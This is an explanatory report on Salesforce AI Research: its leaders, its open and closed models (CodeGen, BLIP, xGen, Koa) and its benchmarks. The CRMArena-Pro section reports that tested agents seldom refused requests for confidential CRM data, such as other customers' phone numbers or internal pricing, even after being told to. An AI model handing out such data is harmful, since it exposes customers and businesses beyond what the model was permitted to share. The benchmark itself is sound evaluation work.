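# Salesforce AI Research under Marc Benioff: Its Leaders, Open Models, Trust Research and Place in His Public Statements

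## How the lab began and who has led it

Salesforce AI Research is the research laboratory of Salesforce, an American software company that Marc Benioff co-founded and still runs. The company was founded in 1999 and, by its own account, set out to automate the work of sales teams over the internet. It now mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps shared records of a firm's customers and gives sales, service and marketing staff tools for dealing with them. The lab used the name Salesforce Research on its earlier papers. It publishes its results, puts many of its models online for anyone to download, and passes some of its work to the company's product teams. Two chief scientists have led it, Richard Socher from 2016 to 2020 and Silvio Savarese since April 2021.

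In a company article of September 2023, Salesforce explained why it does AI research. Caiming Xiong, then the lab's vice president, pointed to the thousands of businesses that keep their data in Salesforce, which he called "an amazing testbed for enterprise AI". Shelby Heinecke, a research manager, said her team always keeps customers in mind. Recruitment probably better explains why the company makes its research public. On the lab's careers page, Salesforce's *Driving innovation for Enterprise AI*, two of the three researchers quoted name open papers or open-source releases as part of the job's appeal. Some of the research also helped the company commercially. Fortune (2024) reported that Salesforce already had language models by 2021, such as CodeGen, which writes computer code, and that this helped it release generative AI products quickly after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

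A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then write, answer questions or produce code. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually describe a model's size by how many it has. If a model has open weights, anyone can download those trained numbers and run the model, though the licence may forbid commercial use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over several steps. In Heinecke's example of a trip to Mexico, an ordinary chatbot suggests what to do there, while an agent goes to the websites and books the tickets.

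### MetaMind and its purchase

Socher finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2014 and launched MetaMind the same year. As a student he had helped to create ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test for image recognition. MetaMind offered businesses deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for analysing text, recognising images and making predictions from databases. According to CIO's *Salesforce buys AI specialist MetaMind to avoid being ‘flanked’*, it started with $8 million from Benioff and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. The journalist Kia Kokalitcheva, in *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind* (2016), reported that MetaMind had raised $8 million in total before its sale. Neither article says how much of the money came from Benioff.

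Salesforce and MetaMind announced the purchase on 4 April 2016 without disclosing the terms. Salesforce confirmed the deal to CIO but declined to give further details. Benioff was on both sides of the sale, as an early backer of MetaMind and as chief executive of Salesforce. Because neither the price nor the size of his stake is public, outsiders can't calculate what he made from it.

His investment is separate from what Salesforce has since spent on the lab, which is also not public. In Calcalist's 2019 interview with Socher, *Awkward Silences Are the Current Obsession of Salesforce's Resident Genius*, the reporter could only describe the team as "of unspecified size" because Salesforce, which then had 40,000 employees, did not like to disclose how it allocated its staff. No budget or headcount for the lab seems to have become public since. This makes claims about how much the company invests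 in research, and comparisons with other corporate labs, hard to check.

Salesforce had also recently bought PredictionIO, a machine learning startup, and before that RelateIQ, the calendar app Tempo AI and the marketing firm MinHash. Analysts who spoke to CIO thought the company was catching up. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights and Strategy judged it "many years behind" its rivals, and Frank Scavo of Computer Economics thought it wanted to buy its way in. Benioff gave a similar account in Fortune's article: "I started buying a bunch of companies and buying a bunch of talent."

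MetaMind's talent mattered more than its existing service. Salesforce closed the service to free users on 4 May and to paying customers on 4 June, but Socher said that the research would continue and that the job openings would remain. Salesforce Research was created shortly after the acquisition, according to VentureBeat (2020), and Socher became chief scientist. Salesforce (2010) had announced JP Rangaswami's appointment as chief scientist six years earlier, before the lab existed, whereas Socher had a research group.

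Later in 2016 Salesforce launched Einstein, its brand for AI features in its CRM software. Fortune credits Socher with helping to launch it, but it is uncertain how much of the first version came from his researchers. Einstein was already out by 4 October, at most six months after the purchase, when Socher gave the interview reported in M+E Connections' *Salesforce's Chief Scientist*. Three years later, Calcalist named the Einstein voice assistant as the first product to come from the lab. Presumably Salesforce's other acquisitions and its own engineers supplied a good part of the original line. In the October interview, Socher said that some AI techniques already worked really well and that others still needed research, and the lab's job was to work on the latter.

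### Socher's four years

Socher was responsible for much more than the lab. In his own biography, *Richard Socher*, he lists fundamental and applied research, product incubation, search, customer service automation and an AI platform that several Salesforce products shared.

The research leaned towards language, and Salesforce dates its work on language models to 2018. *The Natural Language Decathlon*, a paper from Socher's group by Bryan McCann, Nitish Shirish Keskar, Xiong and Socher, treated ten language tasks, including translation and summarising, as questions for a single model to answer. The user picks the task by wording the question. Amplify Partners, a venture firm that has invested in Socher's latest company, describes him as "widely credited for inventing prompt engineering", which means getting a model to do a task by wording its input well, without retraining it. As an investor,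 the firm is not a neutral judge of that, but the paper's method does resemble prompt engineering.

By the end of 2019 the lab was putting most of its effort into speech. Socher spoke to Calcalist at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, which the reporter attended as the company's guest. He described problems that sound trivial but are hard to program. Developers have to determine how long a pause must last before a voice assistant starts talking. In human conversation this depends partly on rank, and chief executives wait less. The assistant must also detect when a caller who rang to ask about an order now wants to change it, and handle accents even though the standard training recordings were mostly "nice, American English". Socher said he preferred speech to computer vision, his former field, because few companies had a use for image recognition, while all of them talk to their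 customers. The resulting voice assistant let sales staff log meeting notes and update CRM records by speaking.

Other projects had little to do with CRM. VentureBeat singles out a method for removing gender bias from AI models and the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which software learns tax policies by trial and error. In June 2020 the lab released a search engine for research on COVID-19. Salesforce (2020) explained that the number of papers on the disease had grown from 29,000 to more than 138,000 between February and May. Salesforce (2019) had already announced the lab's first hub outside Palo Alto, in Singapore, under the computer scientist Steven Hoi. The lab still recruits in both places.

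Socher announced on 13 July 2020 that he was leaving to start a company, which became You.com, at first an AI-powered search engine for the public. He said he would stay on as an adviser. A Salesforce spokesperson called him "instrumental in starting Salesforce on its AI journey" but would not say when he would leave or who would succeed him.

It is unclear who ran the lab next. Savarese did not start until April 2021, up to nine months later, and Salesforce does not appear to have named an interim head. Nothing public shows that Xiong held the post, though he would be a reasonable guess because he was a MetaMind veteran who had risen through the lab's management.

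### Savarese and the turn to agents

The new chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, also came from Stanford. According to *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, a biography from Sea, the internet company whose board he joined in August 2024, he earned a doctorate in electrical engineering from the California Institute of Technology, was an assistant professor at Michigan from 2008 to 2013, and then went to Stanford, where he had tenure from April 2017 until he left for Salesforce in April 2021. He remains an adjunct professor at Stanford.

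His subject was machine vision and robotics. In *'We're Interested in Huge Leaps'*, a Salesforce company interview, he recounts starting with detailed models of how people see, then moving on to how a machine might infer what people are doing and what they intend. For example, a machine shown a family eating might work out from the setting that this is Christmas dinner. He turned to language because people state their intentions in words. He said he left full-time academic life because Salesforce could put research into products that customers use, and because serious AI research now needed computing power and business data on a scale that a company could supply.

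The lab's later agenda seems to reflect this background in part. By 2023 Savarese was promoting "Large Action Models", his early name for agents, and a robot differs from a program that labels pictures in that it acts on the world. The lab's themes in Salesforce's *Advancing enterprise AI* include systems that "perceive, reason, and act across physical and digital environments" and simulated worlds in which agents practise before deployment. Roboticists have long trained machines in simulation because mistakes there cause no physical damage. Savarese draws on that past himself, opening an essay on his company author page, Salesforce's *Silvio Savarese*, in a robotics kitchen at Stanford in 2013.

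Still, the lab had been building language models for three years before he came, and its best-known releases under him were CodeGen and BLIP, a family of models that connect images with text. The rest of the industry turned to agents at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to his background. His training probably influenced how the lab thinks about and tests agents more than its decision to work on them.

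Salesforce's own accounts don't clearly separate the work done under Socher from the work done under Savarese. A company article from September 2023 lists the AI Economist among the contributions to society made by "Savarese and his team." But VentureBeat had listed the project as work from Socher's time in July 2020, nine months before Savarese arrived.

As of 2026, Savarese still leads the lab as executive vice president and chief scientist. Salesforce's *A Global Voice in AI* records his appointment that year to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It also credits him with the idea of Enterprise General Intelligence, his term for AI that is capable and consistent at business tasks. The page lists an operational team under him, with Itai Asseo responsible for incubation and brand strategy, Audrey Cook for research operations and Sridhar Raghavan for product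 management.

Asseo also leads AI Foundry, the lab's programme for turning research into products, which Salesforce announced in early 2026. ChannelDrive's *Salesforce AI Research Unveils AI Foundry to Drive System-Level Enterprise AI* describes how the programme brings researchers together with large customers and university partners to build and test new features in short cycles. Savarese justifies the programme by arguing that the hard problems for businesses have moved from the model to the system around it, where many components have to work together reliably.

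The programme has three areas of investment:

- **Simulation.** A system named eVerse puts agents through thousands of awkward cases, handoffs and judgment calls. Salesforce has used it to stress-test Agentforce Voice, the spoken version of its agent product, and to pilot billing agents for the contact centre of UCSF Health, a hospital system.
- **Ambient intelligence.** This covers software that follows the context of someone's work and offers information before the person asks for it.
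- **Agents that deal with other companies' agents.** The lab is working on shared protocols, logs of decisions and rules for when to call in a human, and it is drafting with Salesforce's lawyers the legal terms on which agents could negotiate.

Some of this is likely older work under a new name. Itai Asseo writes in his profile on the company site that he has led innovation teams with Salesforce's most strategic customers since 2015. AI Foundry adds a formal route from the research group to those customers.

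### Xiong's departure and Recursive

Caiming Xiong, who is missing from that list of leaders, had been with the group since before it belonged to Salesforce. The Org's *Caiming Xiong*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, traces his path from a doctorate at Buffalo and postdoctoral work at the University of California, Los Angeles, on recognising actions in video, to MetaMind and then the Salesforce lab. There he was director for conversational AI and speech recognition, senior director over teams in language and vision, and vice president of AI research and applied AI. His dates are less certain than his last rank, which Salesforce's *Caiming Xiong*, his author page on the company's site, gives as senior vice president of Salesforce Research.

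Xiong left to join Socher again, at Recursive Superintelligence. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement from the venture firm that co-led the investment, names him among the seven people who founded the company with Socher. Salesforce has announced no leaving date, but he most likely moved between late 2025 and May 2026. Pratty, in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (2026), puts the company's incorporation four months before 20 April, so around December 2025. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, carries a photograph of him with other founders at the company's San Francisco office on 12 May 2026.

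Recursive came out of secrecy on 13 May, having raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reported. GV and Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. The company had fewer than 30 employees. Socher runs both Recursive and You.com, which has moved from public search to selling web search tools that AI models use.

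The founders reason that because AI is software and can now write software, an AI system should be able to improve itself. GV says Recursive's system runs experiments, identifies its own limitations, writes benchmarks to measure them and rewrites its own code to improve. It starts with AI research, and the founders hope to move on to fields such as drug discovery. The Star reported doubts from other researchers, who said in May that people still had to supply the new ideas. Socher himself expected the full technology to take years.

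The first results came within months. When Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million cloud computing agreement with Recursive on 28 July, it reported that Recursive's automated research system had set new records on three benchmarks. One was the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human researchers had been cutting the time by seconds for two years. A computer can score every attempt at such a task, so a system can try many variations and keep whatever works. A speed record does not test whether the system can decide which problems are worth the effort, which is what the doubters had questioned.

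## How the open models work: CodeGen, BLIP and xGen

Between 2022 and 2024 the lab released three lines of models with open weights: CodeGen for code, BLIP for images and text, and xGen for general language tasks. Much stronger models now exist, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing the lab with its rivals at the time. The lab's newest model, Koa, came out in September 2026, and Salesforce has not released its weights.

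### CodeGen

In early 2022, nobody outside OpenAI could download a code-writing model as good as OpenAI's Codex. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues set out to provide one in *CODEGEN* (2022). They trained models in four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, first on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, then on open-source code in six programming languages (C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python), and finally on Python alone. Each round started with the parameters from the previous one.

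The models learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and were not given matched pairs of requests and programs. The team thinks the models can still follow a request because programmers' comments often describe in English what the next few lines of code do.

The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each one describes a function, and the model has to write it so that it passes every test. The usual measure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The team generated 200 programs per problem, took the share that passed, and averaged over the problems. The general version is the chance that at least one of k attempts works:

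$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here n is the number of programs generated for a problem and c is the number that passed. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random all fail.

The largest model scored 14.24% after the English stage, 18.32% after the six languages and 29.28% after the extra Python. OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex scored 28.81%. CodeGen had a third more parameters, so I would call this a tie. By then OpenAI also had a newer model, code-davinci-002, which scored 47.0%.

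The more original part of the work was programming in steps. Four of the authors wrote 115 problems, each split into at least three instructions, none of which describes the whole task. In one, the program must turn the address abc.xyz@example.com into the user name "abc xyz". The user first asks for a pattern that recognises email addresses, then supplies the text and asks the program to find an address in it. Later instructions are to remove everything from the @ sign onward, replace punctuation with spaces and print the result. At each step the model receives all the earlier instructions and the code it wrote for them, so it can reuse its variables. The benchmark software then joins the pieces into one program, runs it and checks the output.

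For comparison, the team gave the models the same instructions joined into a single prompt. The largest model's pass rate was 38.74% with the single prompt and 47.34% when the instructions came in steps. The smallest model's rate nearly tripled, from 5.75% to 16.98%. But the two larger models gained nothing on easy problems, so splitting a task seems to help only when the model would otherwise struggle. The instructions were also tidy and came from people who already knew the solution. In 2025, researchers from the lab found that models do much worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit over a long conversation.

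The team released the weights, the training software and the multi-step benchmark, but did not list its Python collection among the releases. The weights carry a BSD licence, which allows commercial use. CodeGen2 and CodeGen2.5 followed in 2023, and the lab does not appear to have released anything newer under that name.

### BLIP and BLIP-2

The first BLIP, from 2022, addressed a problem with the web data used to train models that connect images with text, where the text next to a picture often doesn't describe it. The BLIP team trained one model to write a new caption for each web image and another to remove captions, old or new, that didn't match. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) changed the procedure slightly. BLIP generated ten captions for each web image, a separate model called CLIP ranked them and the original by how well they matched the image, and the team kept the best two.

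BLIP-2's main contribution was to make training require less computation. The team took a good existing image model and a good existing language model and froze both, so their parameters didn't change during training. It trained only the Q-Former, a small network of 188 million parameters that connects the two.

The Q-Former compresses the image. One of the image encoders the team used divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. It describes each of the 256 patches, plus one summary entry, with 1,024 numbers, for a total of 257 × 1,024 = 263,168. The Q-Former has 32 "queries", lists of 768 numbers that training adjusts. They draw information from the encoder's output and come out as 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers, less than a tenth of what went in. Training therefore has to make the queries keep the information most useful for producing text.

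The first of two training stages leaves out the language model. The Q-Former trains on pairs of images and captions with three objectives at once:

- In contrastive learning, it has to score a true pair above mismatched ones. The queries and the text can't exchange information here, since that would give the answer away.
- In text generation, it has to write the caption. The text part of the network has no direct access to the image, so everything it needs must come through the queries.
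- In matching, it has to decide whether a picture and a caption belong together. Queries and text can now interact freely, and the team picked wrong captions that were close to right.

In the second stage, the team attached the frozen language model. A single layer converts each of the 32 outputs to the size of the language model's word representations, and the results go in front of the text like 32 extra words. The Q-Former then trains until the language model can produce the right text from them. Training the largest version through both stages took less than nine days on one machine with 16 graphics processors.

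Li and colleagues compared BLIP-2 with Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on answering questions about images, a task neither model had been trained for. BLIP-2 scored 65.0 on the VQAv2 benchmark and Flamingo scored 56.3. But BLIP-2's result depended heavily on the choice of language model. The version that scored 65.0 used Google's FlanT5, which had already been trained to follow instructions. With Meta's OPT, BLIP-2 scored at most 52.6.

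BLIP-2 scored 45.9 on OK-VQA, where the questions need outside knowledge, while Flamingo scored 50.6. The BLIP-2 paper suggests that Flamingo did better because its much larger language model held more knowledge. The paper's results fit this explanation, since moving to a bigger FlanT5 added 5.2 points on OK-VQA and only 2.0 on VQAv2.

The lab released the code and weights of both BLIP models under permissive licences. But the OPT versions of BLIP-2 contain a model that Meta licensed for non-commercial research only.

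### From XGen-7B to xGen-small

XGen-7B was the lab's attempt at a general language model that could handle long documents. Most open models of mid-2023 had been trained on sequences of at most about 2,000 tokens. In *XGen-7B Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Xie and colleagues (2023) increased the length to 8,000 in stages. They trained the model on 800 billion tokens in sequences of 2,000, then 400 billion in sequences of 4,000 and 300 billion in sequences of 8,000. The training text included code in Apex, Salesforce's own programming language.

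Training in stages reduces computation because attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, needs about L² comparisons for a sequence of length L. N tokens make N/L sequences of that length, so the total is about N × L comparisons. Counting tokens in billions and lengths in thousands, the staged plan takes 800 × 2 + 400 × 4 + 300 × 8 = 5,600 units of attention work. Training on 8,000-token sequences throughout would take 1,500 × 8 = 12,000. The plan cuts the attention work by more than half, though the rest of the computation stays the same.

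The obvious rival was Meta's LLaMA-7B, whose design XGen-7B closely followed. XGen-7B trained on half as much text again, but the results were mixed:

| Test | XGen-7B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions with five examples | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 39.1 | 34.0 |
| HumanEval, Python (pass@1) | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| ARC challenge, science questions | 41.2 | 44.8 |
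| Winogrande, common sense | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| PiQA, everyday physics | 75.5 | 78.7 |

Its advantage on long text also probably came more from training on the task than from its longer window. One instruction-tuned version, meaning one trained further on example requests and answers, scored 29.3 for overlap with reference summaries of screenplays, while the best rival scored 18.9. But the examples for that version included some from the same collection of screenplays. Another version, which could read just as much text but hadn't trained on those examples, scored 9.0, below every rival.

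Salesforce released the base models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but limited the instruction-tuned versions to research. Nijkamp and colleagues presented the models as open for both uses. Salesforce probably restricted the tuned versions because many of the example answers used to tune them came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competitors.

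In 2024 the lab extended the xGen name to images with xGen-MM, also called BLIP-3. In *BLIP-3*, Xue, Shu and colleagues (2024) dropped the Q-Former because it and its three objectives made large-scale training difficult. They replaced it with a simpler component from Flamingo, BLIP-2's competitor, and trained the whole system except the image encoder to predict text. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 59.2 across a set of image benchmarks, slightly ahead of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision at 58.8. This was the most open release of the three lines because the team promised to publish its datasets along with the weights and training code.

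xGen-small, from 2025, went back to text. It came in versions of 4 and 9 billion parameters, and its main change was a window of 128,000 tokens, sixteen times that of XGen-7B. Salesforce reported strong results on long documents, mathematics and code. Its weights are open too, but apparently for non-commercial use only.

### Koa

Salesforce announced Koa with Nvidia at Dreamforce on 15 September 2026. It is a reasoning model for CRM work, such as routing a service case or updating a sales record. According to LeMagIT's *Koa* (2026), the lab's teams trained it with Nvidia's help. Chen, Niu and colleagues signed *Salesforce Koa* (2026) on behalf of both the lab and Agentforce, the company's agent business, so it is unclear who did what.

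The team trained Koa from Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model whose weights, datasets and training recipes NVIDIA has published. The new part is how it generated practice tasks. Salesforce customers configure their agents in a language called Agent Script, specifying which tools an agent may use and how it should pass requests along. The team turned such scripts into simulated conversations with customers of different temperaments. A smaller frozen model plays the customer, imitates the tools and evaluates the outcome.

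The judge scores the agent against a list of the customer's needs. If the agent resolves three out of four, it gets a reward of 0.75. If it makes the same tool call twice in a row, it gets zero. An answer that depends on customer data counts only if it came from a successful tool call, so a lucky guess at a delivery date doesn't count. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Chen and colleagues applied this method, called reinforcement learning, directly to Nvidia's model. At the launch, a Salesforce executive told reporters that the company had also used supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*).

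On CRMAgentBench, a set of 97 simulated CRM tasks, Koa completed 87%. Nvidia's original model completed 79%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 82%, and GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91%. Koa's lead over GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, is only about four tasks.

Benioff described the model in grander terms, saying, "With Koa, the knowledge is put inside the model itself" (Goldstuck, 2026, *Salesforce packs 27 years of CRM know-how into Koa*). He meant what Salesforce has learned about how businesses work. Chen and colleagues measured something close to this by training first on general tasks and then on tasks built from Salesforce's own scripts. On an internal test with human-labelled answers, the second round raised the rate of fully correct tool calls from 82.5% to 84.2%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-5.5. On a synthetic test, the rate stayed at 84.5% after the second round,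 compared with 90.2% for GPT-5.5.

The second round also made Koa worse at detecting when none of its tools fits a request, and its score on a public benchmark fell from about 72% to 63%. This is probably because the reward favours acting through tools.

Salesforce also advertised "three times fewer errors" than leading models on CRM Bench, its own test. The published scores don't match this claim. Koa scored 0.87, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.90 for GPT-5.5. Salesforce may be counting errors differently.

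Koa's weights are not open. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia’s Nemotron* that Salesforce controls them and runs the model on its own infrastructure. Customers can select Koa inside Agentforce but can't download it. It started with six pilot customers, including Formula 1 and the accounting software firm Xero, and Salesforce expected to make it generally available in the United States in winter 2026.

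## What the lab's research on trustworthy AI found

In the lab's papers, trust has a practical meaning, much narrower than in Benioff's "trust revolution" speech. The researchers want an AI system to answer correctly, do as well on the tenth attempt as on the first, protect confidential data and treat people fairly. Loss of human control and catastrophic risk don't seem to be among the lab's main subjects. Salesforce (2026) lists nine papers in the main programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that starts on 6 December, and none is about either. The lab may have written about them elsewhere, but in their better-known papers its researchers discuss more immediate harms: misuse of generated text, bias in training data and, in CodeGen's case, unsafe code.

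Two parts of the company outside the lab also deal with trust. One is the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, which gives advice and writes policy, such as rules on what customers may do with Salesforce's products, rather than running experiments.

The Einstein Trust Layer is Salesforce's set of protections around the language models its customers use. Salesforce says one part scans text for toxic content, scores how likely the text is to be inappropriate and stores what it flags for review. The lab does some of the research behind the product, including SFR-Guard, a family of models that Salesforce trained on public data and its own CRM data.

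### CTRL and "Explain Yourself!"

In September 2019, under Socher, the lab released CTRL, a text generator with 1.63 billion parameters. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, wanted to make such models easier to steer. They put a "control code" at the start of each training passage to mark where it came from, so the model learned to predict each word from the code c as well as from the earlier words:

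$$p(x|c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

When a user types "A knife" after the code for horror stories, the model generates text about a scream and a spider. After the code for product reviews, it generates a review with a rating of 4.0, in which the knife "is a tool and this one does the job well". The evidence that the codes control the output consists mostly of samples like these, so it is unclear how often a code produces what the user wants.

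The team also used the model in reverse, to estimate which sources a sentence most resembles. Small changes to a sentence could change the result. "Global warming is a lie" most resembled text from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but with a full stop added, it most resembled text from one for unpopular opinions. Keskar and colleagues warned that the method can't show whether a statement is true.

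Earlier that year OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, a slightly smaller model, because it feared misuse. The CTRL team released its model in full but took precautions. Experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the plan beforehand, and the researchers worked through scenarios of malicious use. They published a code of conduct with the model and asked users to email the team about how they were using it, so that the team could watch for harm. The team acknowledged that the code had no legal force, and the lab couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it. Whether the precautions prevented any misuse is unknown.

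A few months before CTRL, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, tried to get models to give reasons for their answers. They used multiple-choice questions, such as what people aim to do when they eat a hamburger with friends (have fun). Online workers wrote a short reason for each correct answer, and the team trained OpenAI's first GPT model to write similar reasons without access to the correct answer. A separate model, Google's BERT, then picked an option based on the question and the generated reason.

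The system scored 64.7% on the first version of the test, which had three options per question. That was ten points above the previous best, but people scored 95.3%. Shortly before the team submitted the final paper, the test's organisers released a harder version with five options. The generated reasons didn't help on this version, where the system scored 55.7% and BERT alone scored 56.7%. Scores also fell slightly on two other common-sense tests.

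Even where accuracy rose, the reasons probably didn't explain the answers. One model wrote the reason and another chose the answer, and the two didn't always agree. Asked where to keep spare linen near your socks, GPT wrote a reason that correctly named the dresser drawer, but BERT chose something else. The reasons did have some influence, because accuracy fell from 60% to 30% when the team swapped in misleading ones for 50 questions. Rajani and colleagues also noticed that the original questions used female pronouns more often in negative contexts, and warned that their own data had inherited this bias.

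### CRMArena-Pro

By 2025, under Savarese, the lab was testing whether agents could do office work. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) invented two companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. They used a language model to generate 29,101 records for the first and 54,569 for the second, then loaded each set into its own Salesforce system with no real customers. About two-thirds of the experienced CRM users who tried both systems rated the data realistic or highly realistic.

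There are 19 tasks, with 100 questions per task for each company. Some require the agent to search a database and do a calculation. Others require it to search emails and call transcripts, follow workflow rules, or check whether a sales quote breaks company policy. In the single-turn version, the agent gets the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, another language model plays the user and reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for what is missing.

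The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. These are the average scores, in percent, for four of them:

| Model | Business sales, single-turn | Business sales, multi-turn | Consumer sales, single-turn | Consumer sales, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |
| o1 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 49.5 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 18.3 |

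Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell 19 percentage points at the company selling to businesses and 28 at the one selling to consumers. Huang and colleagues summarise the result as a drop from about 58% to 35%, but those two figures come from different companies.

Scores also varied a lot by type of task. On single-turn tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% and 90% on workflow rules at the two companies, but only about 35% on searching text. The team read 20 of the model's failed conversations and found that the model never obtained all the information it needed in nine of them, while the simulated user was at fault in only one.

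The benchmark also includes 480 requests that an agent should refuse, such as those for another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules. In the published results, which cover the company selling to businesses, no model refused more than 3% of them without instructions to do so. After the team added those instructions, the single-turn refusal rate rose to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's score on customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, although a few models' scores did not fall.

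The standard instructions partly explain the near-zero rate. They were written for ordinary tasks, and the right answer to some of those tasks was the kind of internal figure that the agent was now supposed to withhold. An agent has little basis for refusing unless someone tells it who may see what. The results with explicit instructions are more worrying, since eight of the nine models still refused fewer than four in ten requests. A business would be safer limiting which records an agent can open than relying on the agent to keep them secret.

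The benchmark, which Savarese co-authored, runs on Salesforce's software, but the team did not test the company's Agentforce. Agents tested on the original CRMArena called the right functions less than 65% of the time, and Salesforce argued in an article about that benchmark that companies need systems "purpose-built for business". Low scores for other companies' models don't show that Salesforce's own would do better.

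CRMArena-Pro's data and code are public, so other researchers can rerun it, but it is unclear whether anyone has reproduced the scores. The paper was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, according to the reference list of *ERPBench* (2026), a later benchmark for business agents. The scores are now dated. Newer models did much better on CRMAgentBench, the smaller test that Salesforce used for Koa, although the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

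### Why models get lost in conversation

The drop between single-turn and multi-turn work also occurs outside CRM. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce measured it on six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They took 600 instructions that would normally fit in one message and split each into pieces.

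In one of the problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay keeps only 12 snowballs an hour.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. (The researchers also describe a fall from 90% to 65%, a drop of only 28%, so the two figures must average different things.) GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93.0 to 46.0. When the models got all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording caused little of the drop.

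The team ran each instruction ten times, which let them separate ability from consistency. They took a model's score in its better runs, the 90th percentile, as its aptitude. Its unreliability U is the gap between its good runs and its bad ones:

$$U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Aptitude fell by 16% in the split conversations, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still solve the problem, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. They tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on the wrong answer.

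Simple fixes helped only a little. Repeating all the earlier facts at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received the complete instruction at once. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how models pick words left unreliability (U) at around 30. The researchers advise users to start a new conversation and put everything into the first message.

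CodeGen, by contrast, scored higher when its instructions came in steps. The two results are compatible because each of CodeGen's steps was a complete small job, such as finding the email address in a text, whose code stayed useful afterwards, while in the snowball problem a new fact can change the whole answer. Laban and Hayashi's translation test supports this explanation. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini two more sentences to translate at each turn, and neither did noticeably worse than with the whole document.

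Real conversations may be even harder, because the simulated user always supplied every fact in the end. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work at neither company, accept that the drop exists but attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They also report a method that reduces the loss. The two views are closer than they sound, since Laban and Hayashi had also found that the models kept most of their ability.

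### Is Enterprise General Intelligence measurable?

Savarese has made consistency half of the lab's stated goal. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, "a moving target". He proposed Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) as a better target for companies. Salesforce rates systems on a grid whose axes are capability and consistency.

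The lab describes the obstacle as "jagged intelligence", a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had used in 2024 for models that solve hard problems but fail easy ones. To measure it, Salesforce released SIMPLE, a set of 225 reasoning questions that includes a version of the puzzle about getting a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river. Under the criterion in the *SIMPLE* paper, at least 10% of high school students must be able to solve each question in an hour with pen and paper. That is a loose standard for "simple", since a question could qualify even if 90% of students failed it.

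Independent work supports the basic observation. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, found that even reasoning models failed on well-known puzzles edited to be trivial. The gap between models and people may be closing, though. On SimpleBench, an unrelated set of trick questions with a similar name, the top model in 2026, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for a group of nine people.

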